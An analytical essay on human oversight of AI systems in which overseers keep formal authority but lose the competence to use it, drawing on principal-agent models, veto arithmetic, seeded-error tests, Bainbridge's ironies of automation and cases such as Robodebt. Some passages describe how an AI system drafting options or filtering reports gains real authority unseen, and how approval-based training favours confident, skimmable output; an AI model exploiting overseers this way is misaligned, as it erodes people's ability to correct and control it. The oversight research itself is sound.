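# Formal control of AI systems without the competence to exercise it

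## Holding the right to decide and being able to decide well

Organisations that use AI systems to make or prepare important decisions usually keep a person in charge, such as a caseworker who signs the letter or a doctor who confirms the diagnosis. This is often a legal requirement. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires natural persons to oversee AI systems in high-risk uses. But a person can have the right to approve or stop a system without understanding its work well enough to know when to use that right. As AI systems take on more of the work, people may keep formal control over decisions that they are no longer able to judge.

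Two invented cases show the problem at opposite ends of government. In the first, a benefits officer works in a city welfare office where an AI system recommends an award or a refusal for every disability claim and attaches a page of reasons. No recommendation takes effect until the officer signs it. The officer assessed claims by hand for ten years before the system arrived, and now signs about forty recommendations a day.

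A finance minister has to approve a budget rule that Parliament expects in two weeks. The rule is a formula that ties each region's grant to its population, its unemployment and a forecast of tax revenue. An AI system drafted it and produced two hundred pages of simulations to support it. The ministry's economists can read the pages, but none of them can rebuild the model or change one term of the formula without disrupting the rest.

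### Formal control and competence

Formal control is the recognised right to approve, refuse, change or stop what a system does, whether or not the holder uses that right well. It usually takes the form of legal authority, a veto or an oversight role. Legal authority assigns a decision to someone, as a constitution assigns the budget to ministers and parliaments. When someone holds a veto, a proposal has no effect until they agree to it, as with the benefits officer. Someone in an oversight role watches a system that otherwise runs by itself and may step in. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) base their definition of human oversight on monitoring and intervening, and add that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to do so. These forms overlap in practice. An overseer is anyone who holds one or more of them, from a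 case officer to a legislature.

Competence is the ability to tell whether a proposal is good, to notice when it is wrong, and to choose or carry out something better. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a similar account, with four conditions a person must meet to reduce risk: causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" to the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Epistemic access means knowing enough, including which action would avert the harm, though the overseer may be unsure or even ignorant about the rest. This condition is slightly too broad here because it covers both having the facts and being able to understand them, and an expert who lacks the facts needs different help from a novice who has them.

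Judging, noticing and having an alternative can each fail while the other two remain. Suppose the welfare office adopts a new scoring method that weighs combinations of illnesses. The officer still spots a misread medical letter and could still process the claim under the old manual. But when the system proposes a middling award for a claimant with two moderate conditions, the officer cannot tell whether it is fair.

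An officer who judges cases well can still fail to notice an error. When given a single file and told that it contains a mistake, the officer finds the mistake within minutes and works out the right award. But the officer signs the same file when it is unmarked and twenty-seventh in a pile of forty.

The minister may understand the rule's flaws but have no alternative to it. An adviser shows that the rule would halve one region's grant in a recession, and the minister understands and agrees. But nobody can fix the formula in two weeks, last year's rule has expired, and refusing the new one would leave every region without a grant. The minister therefore knowingly approves a bad rule, without the ignorance that people tend to associate with incompetent oversight.

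Competence can also belong to an office rather than to one person. Gaube and colleagues expect oversight to be spread over several people, with an operator watching single outputs, a domain expert taking the borderline cases and developers following the system's behaviour over time. A minister who cannot do the algebra is nothing new, and no cause for alarm if someone else in the office can. The budget case is hard because no one in the office can.

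### Four combinations

Authority and competence vary independently, which gives four positions.

| | Has the competence | Lacks the competence |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds formal control** | A senior radiologist who still reads scans and may overrule the AI tool | The finance minister with the budget rule |
| **Holds no formal control** | A statistician who finds the flaw in a grading algorithm but has no power to change it | A claimant who receives a refusal without reasons or a right of appeal |

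The statistician has real counterparts. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes the episode. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

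Failures of that kind are fairly easy to see, because the people who know better complain. Authority without competence is harder to notice. When an overseer loses competence, moving from the top left of the table to the top right, the statute, the job title and the signature all stay the same. In economists' terms, the minister keeps formal authority while real authority, meaning effective control over the outcome, passes to whoever prepares the proposal. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that regulation can guarantee the possibility of intervention, but not that the person intervening can still tell whether it is time to do so.

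### Deskilling, disempowerment and stagnation

Deskilling is one of three ideas often associated with authority without competence. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines it as the atrophy of a skill that a learner once had, through sustained disuse while AI does the task. Deskilling happens to a person over time, whereas authority without competence is a mismatch between an officeholder's competence and the decisions that come with the post. The benefits officer may lose competence through deskilling, but the minister never knew how to write a budget formula and so has no such skill to lose. A ministry can also fall behind while its economists keep all their skills, because the proposals they receive have become harder.

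*AI as Teammate* also describes deskilling as easy to detect, since people start doing worse on assessments they used to pass. That is plausible in a medical school, which keeps assessing people. But a welfare office that never re-examines its officers has no scores to compare, so it would notice deskilling only through its mistakes, and might not notice it at all.

Some deskilling does no harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars while gaining access to GPS. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what they value, or to act on what they value. A similar test works for overseers. The officer can forget the layout of the old paper forms without weakening control,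 but the check depends on knowing what a credible medical letter looks like.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call humans disempowered when they cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought, and they worry that this reason to serve people weakens as AI systems replace both. People could lose influence this way while fully understanding what was happening. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how accumulated delegation might also leave people with formal authority but no effective influence, if they lost every realistic means of restoring that influence.

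An overseer who lacks competence may lose influence, but can also keep much of it. A minister who cannot judge the budget rule still has considerable influence if they can change the supplier, commission a rival draft or drop the scheme next year. Sienicki and Sienicki ask only that people be able to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements, not that they supervise every action or understand every component. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, uses a broader term, enfeeblement, for the gradual erosion of human capabilities and agency through overdependence on AI. The term is useful for naming a trend, but too broad to show whether a given officer has lost skill, influence or both.

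Stagnation, finally, means that a society stops improving. This might happen if nobody could tell a better proposal from a worse one, but either problem can occur without the other. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy with fast technical progress and rising output in which humans play a shrinking part in decisions. A country can also stagnate for decades under officials who fully understand what they approve.

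### Why people sign without judging

Rubber-stamp oversight is approval that the overseer would have given regardless of the proposal's quality. Identifying it requires knowing what the overseer would have done with a bad proposal, which is hard to observe. An officer who receives forty sound recommendations and approves them all may have checked each one carefully, so a low override rate (the share of recommendations that the overseer changes or refuses) does not by itself prove rubber-stamping.

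Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for a process that is effectively automated, with a human included only to rubber-stamp the result. Wagner offers seven criteria for recognising it, including the operator's qualifications, the time available, access to information, the authority to change a decision, and how much legal liability the operator bears. Heavy liability is a warning sign because it suggests that the organisation wants someone to blame when the system fails. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, give a similar list under the heading of "fictional human oversight". Neither list presents incompetence as the usual cause, and there are good reasons to treat it separately from the other criteria.

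Wagner cites an estimate from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. With so little time, even a brilliant guard will rely on whatever the screen shows, as a mediocre one would. Penalties for refusing to follow a system can have the same effect on people who have the time and the skill. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices, which staff were responsible for reviewing. EDPS judges that the staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system. But management set targets for the volume of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review, so more training would have done little for the claimants.

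In most real cases, a lack of competence is harder to separate from other obstacles to control. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and client advisers had the authority to change the result. According to the EDPS, the advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on overrides; the system presented its results in a form that made them difficult to assess; and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Any one of these problems might have been enough to undermine the advisers' control. Because they occurred together, we cannot tell from the Polish case how much the lack of competence contributed.

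The remedy depends on what the operator lacks. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload per shift for operators who are rushed, plain-language summaries and confidence scores for those who lack information, and a power to halt the system without reprisal for those who are afraid to intervene. Its measures for competence are different, and include a record of the skills that each post needs and periodic tests of how operators decide without the system. Competence also takes longer to restore. A manager can introduce a workload limit within days, but rebuilding a ministry's ability to model its own budget takes years, even if the people who could teach it are still there.

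The wrong remedy can make decisions worse, as when an explanation makes a bad recommendation more convincing. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

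A rough way to isolate competence is to imagine the other obstacles gone. If an overseer has ample time, the full file and a credible promise that refusing a proposal won't hurt them, but still approves good and bad proposals alike, the most likely remaining explanation is a lack of competence.

It is not quite the only one, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it, or to miss a problem that the system did not flag. Sterz and colleagues quote a description of it as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people rely on the recommendation instead of looking for themselves. Even a fully competent person can do this, as the officer does with the twenty-seventh file.

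Evaluation asymmetry is a different problem: the gap between what a system can produce or argue for and what its overseer can check. Vigilance does not close this gap, because the finance minister may distrust all two hundred pages and still be unable to tell which is wrong. If the AI system can answer each objection with fifty more pages in an afternoon, while the ministry needs a month to test one of them, asking for further justification widens the gap.

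Writers hold four broad views about the gap between having the right to decide and being able to decide well. The first, which has roots in a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is that control becomes nominal as people lose the skill they used to gain by doing the work. The second is that authority works without understanding, since people have long directed specialists whose work they could not do. Many regulators hold a third view and rely on law and training to keep overseers competent. Critics of case-by-case review hold a fourth, and would rather move the effort to institutional oversight, which examines whether and how an organisation should use a system at all. Much of the disagreement is about four questions: whether overseers catch the errors they are meant to catch, whether people keep the skill to judge work once they hand it over, whether they can check work they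 could not do themselves, and whether a state can keep real power over systems it does not understand.

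## Why an overseer who cannot judge approves what is proposed

A minister who signs a budget rule without understanding it may be making the best choice available. Aghion and Tirole (1997) explained why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, using an economic model of a boss and a subordinate. They had companies and governments in mind, but most of the argument also applies when the subordinate is an AI system.

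### The model

A principal holds the right to decide, and an agent looks for a project to propose. At least three projects are possible, and they all look alike before anyone investigates. At least one would do real damage. If no project goes ahead, both get a payoff of zero.

The principal's best project is worth B to the principal. The agent may prefer a different one, perhaps because it involves less work or helps the agent's career. An AI system may favour the wrong project if its developers trained it towards something other than what the principal wants. When the agent's preferred project goes ahead, the principal gets αB on average, where α is the congruence between the two sides. Aghion and Tirole let α take any value above 0 and up to 1. If α is 0.9, a principal who lets the agent choose gets 90% of B on average.

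Both the principal and the agent can investigate. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent has probability e of learning the same. Reaching probability E takes the principal time and effort g(E), and each further increase in E takes more than the last.

With probability E, then, the principal knows the projects, picks the best and gets B. With probability (1 − E)e, only the agent knows, proposes its own favourite, and the principal gets αB on average. If neither knows, nothing happens. The principal's expected payoff is therefore

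E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

The middle term is based on the assumption that a principal who knows nothing approves the proposal. Approval is the best of this principal's three options. It brings αB on average, which is more than zero, whereas refusing brings zero and blindly choosing another project is worse than refusing because it risks picking the damaging one. This holds for any proposal, so the principal approves whatever the agent proposes, which is rubber-stamp oversight in the full sense. The principal could still overrule the agent at any moment but has no reason to, so real authority passes to the agent.

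### Why it pays less and less to stay informed

The principal also chooses how hard to investigate. Suppose E rises slightly. In the extra cases where the principal now knows the projects, the gain is B, where relying on the agent would have brought eαB. The difference is (1 − αe)B. It pays to keep investigating until the next bit of effort costs exactly that much:

g′(E) = (1 − αe)B

Here g′(E) is the cost of a small further increase in E. With B = 100 and α = 0.9, the right-hand side is 55 if the agent finds its project half the time, but only 14.5 if it finds it 95% of the time. The principal therefore gains less from also knowing the subject when the agent is better or its aims are closer to the principal's.

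Suppose the ministry once understood its budget well enough to judge proposals 60% of the time, but now can do so 5% of the time. B is still 100 and e is still 0.95, and we leave out the cost g.

| Congruence (α) | Payoff when E = 0.6 | Payoff when E = 0.05 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.2 | 86.2 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | 71.4 | 32.1 | 39.3 |

The share of decisions that the agent really makes is (1 − E)e, so it rises from 38% to 90% in both rows. With high congruence, the ministry loses little, and it is better off if not keeping up saves it more than 8 points of effort. With low congruence, the same loss of understanding reduces its payoff by more than half.

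Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI pushes organisations towards the right-hand side of this table. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. In the model's terms, e rises while g stays high. They add that a firm which deploys unverified systems keeps the gains and leaves much of the risk to others. If so, the firm's own B understates what is at stake, and the firm will check less than the public would want even when it calculates correctly.

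Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to a human and an AI working for the same organisation. Only the human needs to put in effort to learn about the projects. The human puts in less effort as the AI improves, even when the human has the final say, because the AI's recommendation is a good fallback. Human effort falls further when the AI has the final say. In their simplest version, with a congruence of 0.9 between the human and the organisation, an AI with decision authority has to find the right project about 89% of the time before the organisation does better with it than without it. Below that level, the organisation loses more from the reduced human effort than it gains from the AI.

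There is some evidence that people respond this way. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. But the same people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. Their effort fell without a matching rise in trust, so the findings only partly fit the model, in which an uninformed principal goes along with the agent.

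*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested the model in a laboratory, with participants playing principal and agent for money. The model correctly predicted the direction in which behaviour changed with the payoffs, but participants who held authority worked harder to become informed than their financial interest justified, and this did not fade with practice. Principals were also reluctant to give up authority, doing so only about 40% of the time when it would have raised their expected earnings. Real overseers may therefore stay alert for longer than g′(E) = (1 − αe)B implies. However, participants in the experiment simply paid for a chance, which they set from 0 to 100%, of learning what the projects were worth. The result is evidence about willingness to investigate, and we can learn little from it about people who investigate and still don't understand.

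### What shifts real authority downwards

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give subordinates more real authority while the superior keeps the formal right to decide. The most familiar is overload. A principal with many agents has to divide attention among them, so each further hour of checking is harder to spare and E falls for every agent, as it does for the benefits officer with forty files. Urgency also reduces checking. Waiting gives the principal more time to investigate but uses up the period in which the project is useful, so a short deadline leads to a cursory check. If congruence is high enough, the best policy is not to check at all.

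Having several superiors can weaken control because each leaves the reading to the others. But if investigating becomes much harder for any one person beyond a certain point, several part-time readers may find out more than one diligent reader. Superiors with conflicting aims may veto more often, or the agent may play them off against each other.

Better performance measurement also gives the agent more real authority. If the principal can measure results well enough to pay for them, the agent tries harder to find good projects, and the principal has less reason to look. Aghion and Tirole also list lenient rules and reputation as sources of real authority. A superior may build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, so that subordinates keep using their initiative. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because the superior knows enough to overrule the agent and chooses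 not to. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) treats this restraint as a promise that the boss can always break, because the boss keeps the formal right to decide.

In the original model, a principal who knows less gets more initiative from the agent, because an agent who expects to be overruled puts in less work. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, use the term informal delegation for cases where the manager keeps the right to decide but makes little effort to learn, and so usually accepts what the employee suggests. An AI system doesn't put in less work because it expects to be overruled. A ministry that lets its economists fall behind therefore loses control without gaining the extra initiative that might have made up for it.

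Orzach and Quist also describe the opposite case, in which a manager's knowledge helps the employee by weeding out ideas that would be bad for both. Their example is Steve Jobs, who once asked Apple's designers for 50 versions of a cardboard box before approving one. An overseer who can still weed out bad ideas contributes to the system's work. The original formula leaves this contribution out because its informed principal replaces the agent's choice.

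### Paying people to keep checking

An organisation could try to restore overseers' lost attention by rewarding them for accurate decisions. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their work and its implication that a rational manager may prefer a less reliable system, or give up on oversight and accept occasional failures.

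Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. A reviewer's effort changes the outcome only when the AI is wrong, so a reviewer who accepts everything still collects nearly all the reward. Suppose the chance of catching an error equals the reviewer's effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that effort costs the reviewer half its square. Half effort then costs 0.125 units per task. If the AI errs 2% of the time, inducing that effort takes a reward of 25 units for every correct answer. If the AI errs 0.2% of the time, it takes 250. Checking only a random sample of answers saves no money on rewards, because the reward for each checked answer has to rise to make up for the unchecked ones. More elaborate schemes, such as bonuses that depend on overall accuracy, might slow the increase, but under any rule that depends on accuracy alone, the necessary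 payment grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

Their solution is to plant errors and pay a bonus for catching them. With planted errors in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10 units per catch, the same reviewer again chooses half effort, no matter how rarely the AI itself errs. The bonus averages only a quarter of a unit per task. Planting errors also measures how many mistakes an overseer catches, a check known as a seeded-error test. Incentive design matters in practice too. In an experiment with 180 participants, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that a different payment scheme significantly reduced overreliance on AI advice.

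Both payment schemes assume that a reviewer who tries hard enough will catch every error. This is nearly true of the benefits officer, who finds the mistake in a single marked file within minutes. But no bonus would enable the minister's economists to rebuild the model in two weeks. Planting errors also requires someone who knows the right answers, so an organisation has to set up such a scheme before its last competent people leave.

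### The arithmetic of a veto

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal knows either everything or nothing. Most overseers know something, but a partly competent overseer is not always better than none. An illustration with invented figures shows why.

An AI system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, which means 200 errors and 9,800 sound decisions. An overseer reviews them all, catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overturns 5% of the sound decisions. This corrects 60 errors but creates 490 new ones, so the total rises from 200 to 630.

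The overseer overturned 550 decisions, an override rate of 5.5%, and was wrong in 89% of those cases. Anyone who looked only at the override rate would think the overseer was active and independent.

Review reduces the number of errors only if the overseer corrects more than they create. Write p for the system's error rate, d for the share of errors the overseer catches and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of sound decisions the overseer overturns. The break-even point is where (1 − p)f = pd, which gives

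f = d · p / (1 − p)

With d at 30% and p at 2%, f is about 0.6%. An overseer with that detection rate must therefore leave more than 99 in 100 sound decisions alone to do any good. The requirement becomes stricter as the system improves:

| System's error rate | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors caught at 30% | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 3.3% |
| 2% | 200 | 60 | 0.6% |
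| 0.5% | 50 | 15 | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3 | 0.03% |

Even an overseer who catches every error can do net harm by overturning sound decisions. If 2% of an AI system's decisions are wrong, this happens when the overseer overturns more than about 2% of the sound ones.

These figures treat all errors as equally harmful, which they often are not. If wrongly refusing a disability claim does ten times as much harm as wrongly granting one, and the overseer's overrides only ever turn refusals into awards, the break-even rate is ten times higher. In the 2% example it would be about 6%, and an overseer with a 5% false-alarm rate would do more good than harm. An overseer can also send a doubtful case for a second look instead of reversing it, so that a false alarm does much less harm. Experiments have to establish how many errors real overseers catch. But where an override simply reverses the decision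 and both kinds of error do about the same harm, an overseer who is partly competent and knows their own limits will learn to leave a good system alone, just as an overseer with no competence would.

### Stopping and selecting

Approval was the best choice for Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal because they assume that α is positive. If the agent's proposals did harm on average, approving them would bring less than zero and refusing would still bring zero, so the uninformed principal would do best to refuse everything. An overseer who cannot judge proposals can therefore reject all of them but cannot pick out the bad ones. A minister who distrusts the budget system can switch it off without understanding the algebra, but loses its good rules along with its bad ones.

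The value of being able to refuse a proposal depends on what happens after a refusal. In the model, this fallback is worth zero, but for the minister it is a year in which no region receives a grant. If the average proposal is worth −20 and having no rule is worth −50, even an overseer who expects harm should approve. An overseer who cannot judge proposals should approve them all if the average proposal is better than the fallback, and otherwise refuse them all.

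Even competent overseers have less control when refusing a proposal would leave them with a bad outcome. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed local referendums in which an official who wants the largest possible budget makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. The voters in their model know exactly what they want and what each option would bring. Take a typical voter whose ideal budget is 100 and who dislikes spending above and below it equally. If refusal means a budget of 80, the official can get 120 through. If refusal means 40, the official can get 160, and if it means no budget at all, 200. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters may even be better off when officials can levy some tax without asking them, because the schools could then stay open if voters refused the proposal.

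An AI system that drafts the options is in a position like that official's. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. If an overseer chooses among three drafts from the same system but can't tell them apart, the choice adds no control.

An overseer can sometimes use a veto to get information. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider an agent that knows which of several projects would hurt the principal. The principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has shown that its proposal isn't the harmful one. This gives even an ignorant principal some influence, but it works only with what they call hard information, which the principal can verify once it receives it. Further pages of simulations don't qualify if nobody in the ministry can check them.

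A more serious limit is that the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model knows the value of congruence, α. They treat α as given, though they note that a principal might raise it through recruitment, training or rules that restrict what the agent may do. An overseer who cannot evaluate results has no obvious way to estimate α, which is an average of those results. In the budget example, raising congruence from 0.3 to 0.9 gains a ministry about 23 points if it understands 60% of what it sees, and about 54 points if it understands 5%. The less a ministry understands, the more α matters to it and the harder α is to estimate, unless someone can verify congruence by other means.

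The mistake can also sustain itself. If the ministry believes that α is 0.9, one more unit of understanding seems to be worth only 14.5, so it dismisses its experts. If α is really 0.3, that unit was worth 71.5, but the people who would have noticed the error no longer work there.

### What each view bets on

Aghion and Tirole hold the cost of becoming informed, g, fixed. The view that control becomes nominal as skill is lost assumes that g rises with every year in which people don't do the work, so E, the probability that the overseer becomes informed, falls and becomes harder to restore. The World Economic Forum article gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them and may become less able to recognize a strategic omission.

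Those who think authority works without understanding are relying on high congruence (α). If congruence is high and the fallback is tolerable, an ignorant principal gives up 8 points out of 94, a loss many organisations would happily accept. But such authority fails if congruence is low and nobody can tell.

Supporters of law and training expect these measures to lower g and so keep E up. Training and legal duties to provide time and information both make proposals easier to understand. Supporters are also counting on overseers to catch more errors without vetoing more sound proposals, and to improve at least as fast as the systems do.

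Critics of case-by-case review expect overseers to lose that race. They prefer institutional oversight, in which a single judgement covers all 10,000 decisions. B is then much larger, so under the condition g′(E) = (1 − αe)B, far more investigation is worthwhile than for any single file. This approach assumes that an institution can estimate α for a whole system more reliably than an officer can spot errors one at a time, and that it can keep a fallback good enough to make refusal a real option.

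## The view that human control becomes nominal as skill is lost

On this view, people learn to judge work largely by doing it and get worse at judging it when they stop. Officials who hand their work to AI systems will therefore keep the right to refuse what the systems propose but gradually lose the knowledge they need to use that right.

The idea goes back to Bainbridge (1983). *Ironies of Automation* is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who thought human operators were unreliable automated as much as they could and left the rest to the operators. In practice, this meant watching the automatic controls and taking over when something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both. Most of the argument applies to the finance minister's office, if we suppose the ministry has now relied on its AI system for ten years.

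### From the control room to the ministry

An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Operators who only monitor gradually turn back into beginners, because physical skills fade without use. They also have to take over when conditions are difficult, since a plant that needs manual control usually has something wrong with it. The ministry's economists would be in the same position if the AI system became unavailable during a recession. They once knew roughly how far a region's grant would move if they changed the weight on unemployment. Without that knowledge, they might set the weight too high one year and too low the next, and the regions would hire and dismiss staff to match.

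Operators also need to understand a process well enough to invent a response to a fault they have never seen. Bainbridge thought that this knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and that people who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises will not understand or remember much of it. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the early 1980s, and there was some concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. A ministry could likewise seem to function well until the last economists who had drafted a budget by hand retired.

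A third kind of knowledge concerns the current state of the plant. Manual operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and someone who has to take over suddenly lacks this knowledge. An economist taking over a budget would need to know, among other things, which regions are close to insolvency and what the minister promised them last spring, and might need months to learn it all.

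Bainbridge expected people to fail at monitoring as well as at taking over. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can copy down readings without taking them in. The half-hour limit concerns visual attention and has little to do with a ministry that reads one budget a year. The point about logs is much more relevant to the ministry, because officials can complete a checklist for every proposal without thinking about any of them.

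Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the readings look normal until it is too late to correct the fault. A budget system could do the same if it overestimated tax revenue every year and covered the shortfall from a reserve fund. Each region would receive its full grant until the fund was empty.

A deeper problem is that a company installs a computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check it. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, using the human judgement that the company thought inadequate when it automated them. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concluded. Similarly, if the ministry adopted the AI system because it wrote better rules than the economists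 did, an economist's objection is only weak evidence that a rule is wrong. Bainbridge suggested making the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. The minister could likewise ask for a cruder formula that the economists understand.

Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Operators of a plant that fails once in five years get almost no practice on the job, unlike operators who handle alarms every day, so the company has to pay for their practice separately. That spending is hard to justify after ten years without a failure, when a team of economists kept in reserve looks like waste.

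### What a plant has and a government lacks

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Even a primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process. Ministry economists could practise on economic models, but these are much less reliable than a model of a boiler. If the AI system's own model is the best one available, the economists would be practising on the model they are supposed to check. Bainbridge also pointed out that no simulator can include unknown faults, so training has to teach general strategies for unfamiliar situations.

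Plant operators also have gauges, and Bainbridge endorsed a suggestion to wire the main ones directly to the control panel so that operators don't depend on the computer for all their information. A minister, by contrast, learns about the country from reports, and an AI system may select and summarise all of them. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares this to the position of Chinese emperors, who had the final say but could not read everything that officials sent them. Under the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who began as messengers gained the authority to put some memorials before the emperor and delay others, so they could shape policy without forging anything. In a cruder case at the earlier Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer.

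Niu argues that AI systems can gain similar influence without any plot, because approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the evidence behind it. Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu interprets this to mean that such governments absorb failures internally, where the public cannot see them. But the same pattern would appear if capable governments had fewer failures.

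A government may have no reserve of trained people either. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that checks its work with both people and an automated checker, which sometimes becomes unavailable. Like Aghion and Tirole's principal, the organisation has less reason to invest in its own skill when the checker is better. Their numerical example compares a weaker checker with a stronger one:

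| | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker checker** | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| **Stronger checker** | 99.3% | 21.5% |

The figures come from assumed values, but they show that an organisation can end up with only nominal control without being complacent. The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because the expected costs are lower. It also starts retraining its staff as soon as the checker fails, which closes most of the gap within ten periods.

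Retraining helps only if people start with enough skill to last until it takes effect. Suppose training takes four years and a ministry loses 10% of its skill each year. By Gan and Gan's calculation, the ministry has to start with about 37% more skill than the minimum it needs (1.372 × 0.9³ ≈ 1). An airline short of pilots can try to hire them from another airline, but a country has only one finance ministry, and if banks and universities have handed over the same work to AI, there may be nobody to hire. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace, so the shortage could begin before the AI system arrives.

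Finally, an economist who used to draft budgets knows that something is missing and can ask for practice, but a successor who joined the ministry after the AI system was introduced may think that reading its summaries is the job.

### How overseeing AI agents changes the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. The agent asks for permission so often that users start approving without paying much attention, and its plans and intermediate results arrive faster than anyone can read them. Experienced software developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over a longer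 period, "oversight degrades the overseer", as Mitchell and colleagues put it, because users do less of the underlying work and lose both their skill and their sense of what is going on.

Human control can become nominal because overseers are tired or because they have lost their skill. Approving hundreds of requests is tiring, but rest can cure that. Overseers lose skill because they no longer do the work themselves, and they would lose it just as fast if they supervised nothing. A ministry's review team could therefore be rested and attentive even though nobody on it can write a budget rule.

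Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads well, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the principal's inattention would reduce congruence.

They propose remedies in six categories, most of which a ministry could adapt:

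| Category | Example | How the ministry might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Overseers record their own view before they see the agent's | Economists write down the grants they expect before opening the draft |
| Decision design | The organisation decides which actions need approval | The minister reviews changes to the formula and leaves routine updates alone |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation runs seeded-error tests | An auditor puts a wrong coefficient into a draft |
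| Training and exercises | Overseers regularly do the task without AI | A team calculates one region's grant by hand each year |
| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take breaks and rotate between tasks | Economists alternate between assisted and unassisted work |
| Role design | People who gain from an approval don't oversee it | The official who bought the system doesn't review its drafts |

Of the measures on this list, unassisted work, in exercises or as part of a rotation, is the main way to maintain skill. The others mostly protect attention or reveal its loss. Bainbridge would have objected to some uses of planted errors, since she thought that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. One planted error a year probably wouldn't much reduce the ministry's trust in the system, but the ministry would also learn very little from it.

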